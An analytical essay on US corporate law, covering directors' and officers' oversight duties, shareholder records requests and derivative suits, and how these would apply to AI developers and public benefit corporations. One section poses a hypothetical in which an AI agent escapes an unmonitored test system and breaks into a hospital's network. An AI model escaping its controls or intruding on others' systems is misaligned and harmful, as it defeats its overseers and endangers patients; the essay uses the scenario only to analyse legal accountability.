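For years, directors could usually meet their duty of oversight by having some reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court also considered what the system covered. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and managers had received a series of worrying test results. But the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. The court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only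 ice cream. The company's compliance with some food regulations and the managers' discussions of operations with the board were not enough.

The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company had no regular way of sending safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances too readily. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

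In 2023 the same court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have this duty within their own areas of responsibility. They must gather information, respond to red flags and report serious ones upwards. The suit later failed, partly because the directors had responded to the warnings they received. But the rule matters a good deal at an AI developer, where the head of security may know about a fault months before any director does.

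A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that controlling its models is not mission critical. A board that follows *Marchand* would assign this subject to a committee, put it on a regular agenda and make sure bad news reaches the directors. If the committee receives only favourable summaries, the board has met the first two conditions but perhaps not the third.

### Getting the records

Shareholders usually need the company's own documents before they can sue directors for failing in their oversight. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect the company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some evidence for their suspicion, but much less than they would need to win a lawsuit. Boeing handed over more than 600,000 pages. Minutes can be just as useful when they never mention a danger, because the omission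 can suggest that the board did not monitor it. The Blue Bell shareholders relied on this kind of gap.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and can normally get only certain formal documents, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce an equivalent. To get anything else, such as executives' emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

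Companies had complained that broad searches of their emails were expensive and that lawyers used the threat of them to extract settlements. But the narrower list favours a company that keeps its arguments out of board papers, and may also favour one that only notifies its board. Papers given to directors for a vote on a release are on the list, but if management sends them a risk report for information and they take no action, the company can argue that the report is not.

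Directors have their own right to inspect records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. A director who doubts a summary can therefore ask for the test results behind it and go to court if management refuses.

### If an AI agent broke into a hospital

Suppose a listed developer's board receives four quarterly summaries, each calling the risk from AI agents low. In March two engineers warn the head of security that nobody is monitoring some of the test systems, but he does not pass the warning on. In June an agent escapes from one of those systems and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer pays the hospital $300 million, and a shareholder sues the directors to recover that money for the company.

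The directors would probably win on these facts alone. They received reports from officers whose job was to know, and nothing suggests the directors had reason to doubt those reports. Evidence in the records could change the outcome.

| What the records show | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The board had no committee, agenda item or reporting rule for the safety of its models | The shareholder |
| A committee met every quarter, questioned management and ordered an outside test | The directors |
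| Directors knew about an earlier escape and did not follow it up | The shareholder |
| Directors ordered repairs after an earlier escape, but the repairs failed | The directors |
| Directors knew that the company had stopped following its published safety framework | The shareholder |

A failure to follow the published framework could decide an oversight claim against an AI developer's directors. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for over two years. The judge still found no bad faith, partly because two committees were responsible for the subject and the company had not broken any law about it. California's SB 53, however, makes it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published framework. Directors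 who knowingly let the company break the law are acting in bad faith, even if the breach is profitable. If the framework promised to monitor tests, a shareholder's lawyers would look for evidence that a director knew the monitoring was missing.

The head of security is at greater legal risk than the directors because he received a specific warning on a subject he was responsible for and did not report it upwards. But he may have misjudged one warning among many, and carelessness is not enough to prove a breach of the duty of oversight.

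### Why these claims rarely succeed

The shareholder's suit is "derivative", meaning that the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. To take over that decision, the shareholder must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who can prove only carelessness usually loses before seeing any further evidence. A federal judge in Delaware dismissed a suit for reasons of this kind in June 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (2026).

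Some oversight claims survive motions to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss one concerning the drug maker Teligent. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that another, over sexual misconduct, survived in January 2026 against a company's directors and chief executive.

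The first oversight claim to reach trial concerned Facebook's handling of users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The parties settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, shortly before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (DLA Piper, 2025). The shareholders had sought about $8 billion. They settled for $190 million, which the court approved in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval*, 2026). Because there was no judgment, the limits of the doctrine remain unknown (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*).

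Any money recovered goes to the company, and insurers often pay it, according to Insurance Journal (2023). A shareholder who owned one ten-thousandth of Meta gained at most $19,000 from the $190 million, before lawyers' fees. Hardly any shareholder would fight for years over that, so lawyers tend to drive these cases.

Suing can be even harder outside Delaware. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of its shares, before they can bring a derivative suit. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it went public, so a 3% stake would have cost more than $50 billion. Investors can check SpaceX's bylaws for such a rule.

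The usual defence of these hurdles is that sensible people would refuse to be directors if one bad outcome could ruin them, and that judges who know the outcome may be too harsh on the decision. This is persuasive for honest mistakes. But a director who never hears of a red flag can't be liable for ignoring it, so a board that wanted only to avoid liability might choose a committee that meets regularly and receives bland reports. *Marchand* makes it risky to have no reporting system for a central danger, but it gives directors little reason to improve an adequate one.

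### What Meta's child-safety settlement resolved

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion. The states had accused Meta of encouraging children to use Facebook and Instagram excessively, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal does not release claims by individuals or school districts, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal the same day.

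Governments brought these claims against the company, mainly under consumer-protection and privacy law. The settlement did not resolve whether Meta's directors had set up an adequate reporting system or ignored a red flag, so it is not a precedent on the duty of oversight.

It may still matter in suits about the directors. In 2023 a group of pension and investment funds led by the Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island (2023) brought a derivative suit in Delaware over human trafficking and child exploitation on Meta's platforms. The court paused the suit in June 2024 until related cases in Texas and California were over (Montgomery, 2024, *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*). On November 17, 2026, another shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders, citing the $17 billion settlement (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says,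 Citing $17B Deal*). The payment gives shareholders a large loss to point to, but they still have to prove what the directors knew.

Evidence from the states' trial may help the shareholders. A former Facebook engineering director testified that internal research found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company disclosed. Instagram's head had promoted a "Take a Break" feature that only 1.8% of teenagers used, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Such figures look like red flags if they reached the board, and if they didn't, the shareholders can ask why the company had no system for reporting them to the board.

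The settlement also gives the states better information than Meta's shareholders have. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says that an independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's records and staff, and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. A separate order bars Meta from misleading people about its safety features. Regulators could ask for the same two terms after an AI incident.

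### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Anthropic's directors have a wider duty than Meta's. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that they must balance profit against its public purpose and also consider the people its conduct materially affects. NDTV Profit reports that the company also warns this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and any sizeable fund can meet it.

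A shareholder who sued the directors for sacrificing too much profit, or too little, would probably lose. The directors satisfy the law if their decision was informed, free of personal conflicts, and one that some sensible person would approve. Public benefit corporations must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their purpose, but the board chooses the standards.

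The Long-Term Benefit Trust would find it difficult to bring this suit itself, since its single Class T share is a tiny fraction of the total and has no obvious market value. A better option would be for its directors to win a board vote to have the company sue an officer who had hidden a danger. Nobody would then need to prove that the board was incapable of deciding whether to sue.

Directors must consider the interests of people whom an AI system injures, but the Delaware statute expressly provides that this creates no duty to those people, so they have no claim under these duties. Suppose the attack on the hospital had cost patients and other outsiders $2 billion, and they had recovered only the $300 million from the developer. The shareholder could sue to recover that $300million for the company, plus whatever else the attack cost it, but not the other $1.7 billion. None of the money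 would go to the patients. Patients would have to sue the company under ordinary injury law or rely on regulators.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors should consider the damage their company does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. According to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the Court of Chancery rejected this argument in 2024 because directors have to serve shareholders as investors in that particular company. A pension fund that owns shares in both an AI developer and the businesses its models damage therefore can't use its shares in the developer to claim for its losses on those businesses.

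### A special corporation with two boards

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Carter (2026) argues that voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's trust will not survive commercial pressure. He proposes that Delaware create an "Artificial Intelligence Corporation" with a management board and a separate technical oversight board, adapted from the German system. The law would also set mandatory checkpoints in AI development and give the company enforceable duties.

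In Germany, the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board, and nobody may sit on both. The same structure at an AI developer would separate advice from oversight, as Adams and Ferreira suggest. Gates set by law would also be harder to change than those in a safety framework, which a company can rewrite several times a year. If the oversight board had to vote at each gate, shareholders could probably inspect the papers behind its decisions under section 220.

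But a second board still depends on the first for most of its information. Wirecard, a German payments company, had a supervisory board but still collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out to be missing. Members with technical expertise could ask better questions, but few people have that expertise, and many of them work for developers or own shares in them. Mandatory gates can also become obsolete. This happened to Anthropic's own rule that the board approve evaluations in advance, and a legislature would be much slower to change such a rule.

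Delaware also can't make companies stay. Several, including Tesla and Dropbox, have left after unpopular court rulings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. A developer that disliked the new form could move to Texas, as SpaceX did. Carter's idea would therefore work better as a condition in federal law that applied wherever a developer was incorporated.

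Fan and Nguyen's milder alternative would require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, which is cheaper and easier to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees, but the committees' powers differ enormously. A law that required only a committee would not give it the power to halt a release or the right to see original test results, nor would it give anyone besides shareholders a way to enforce either.
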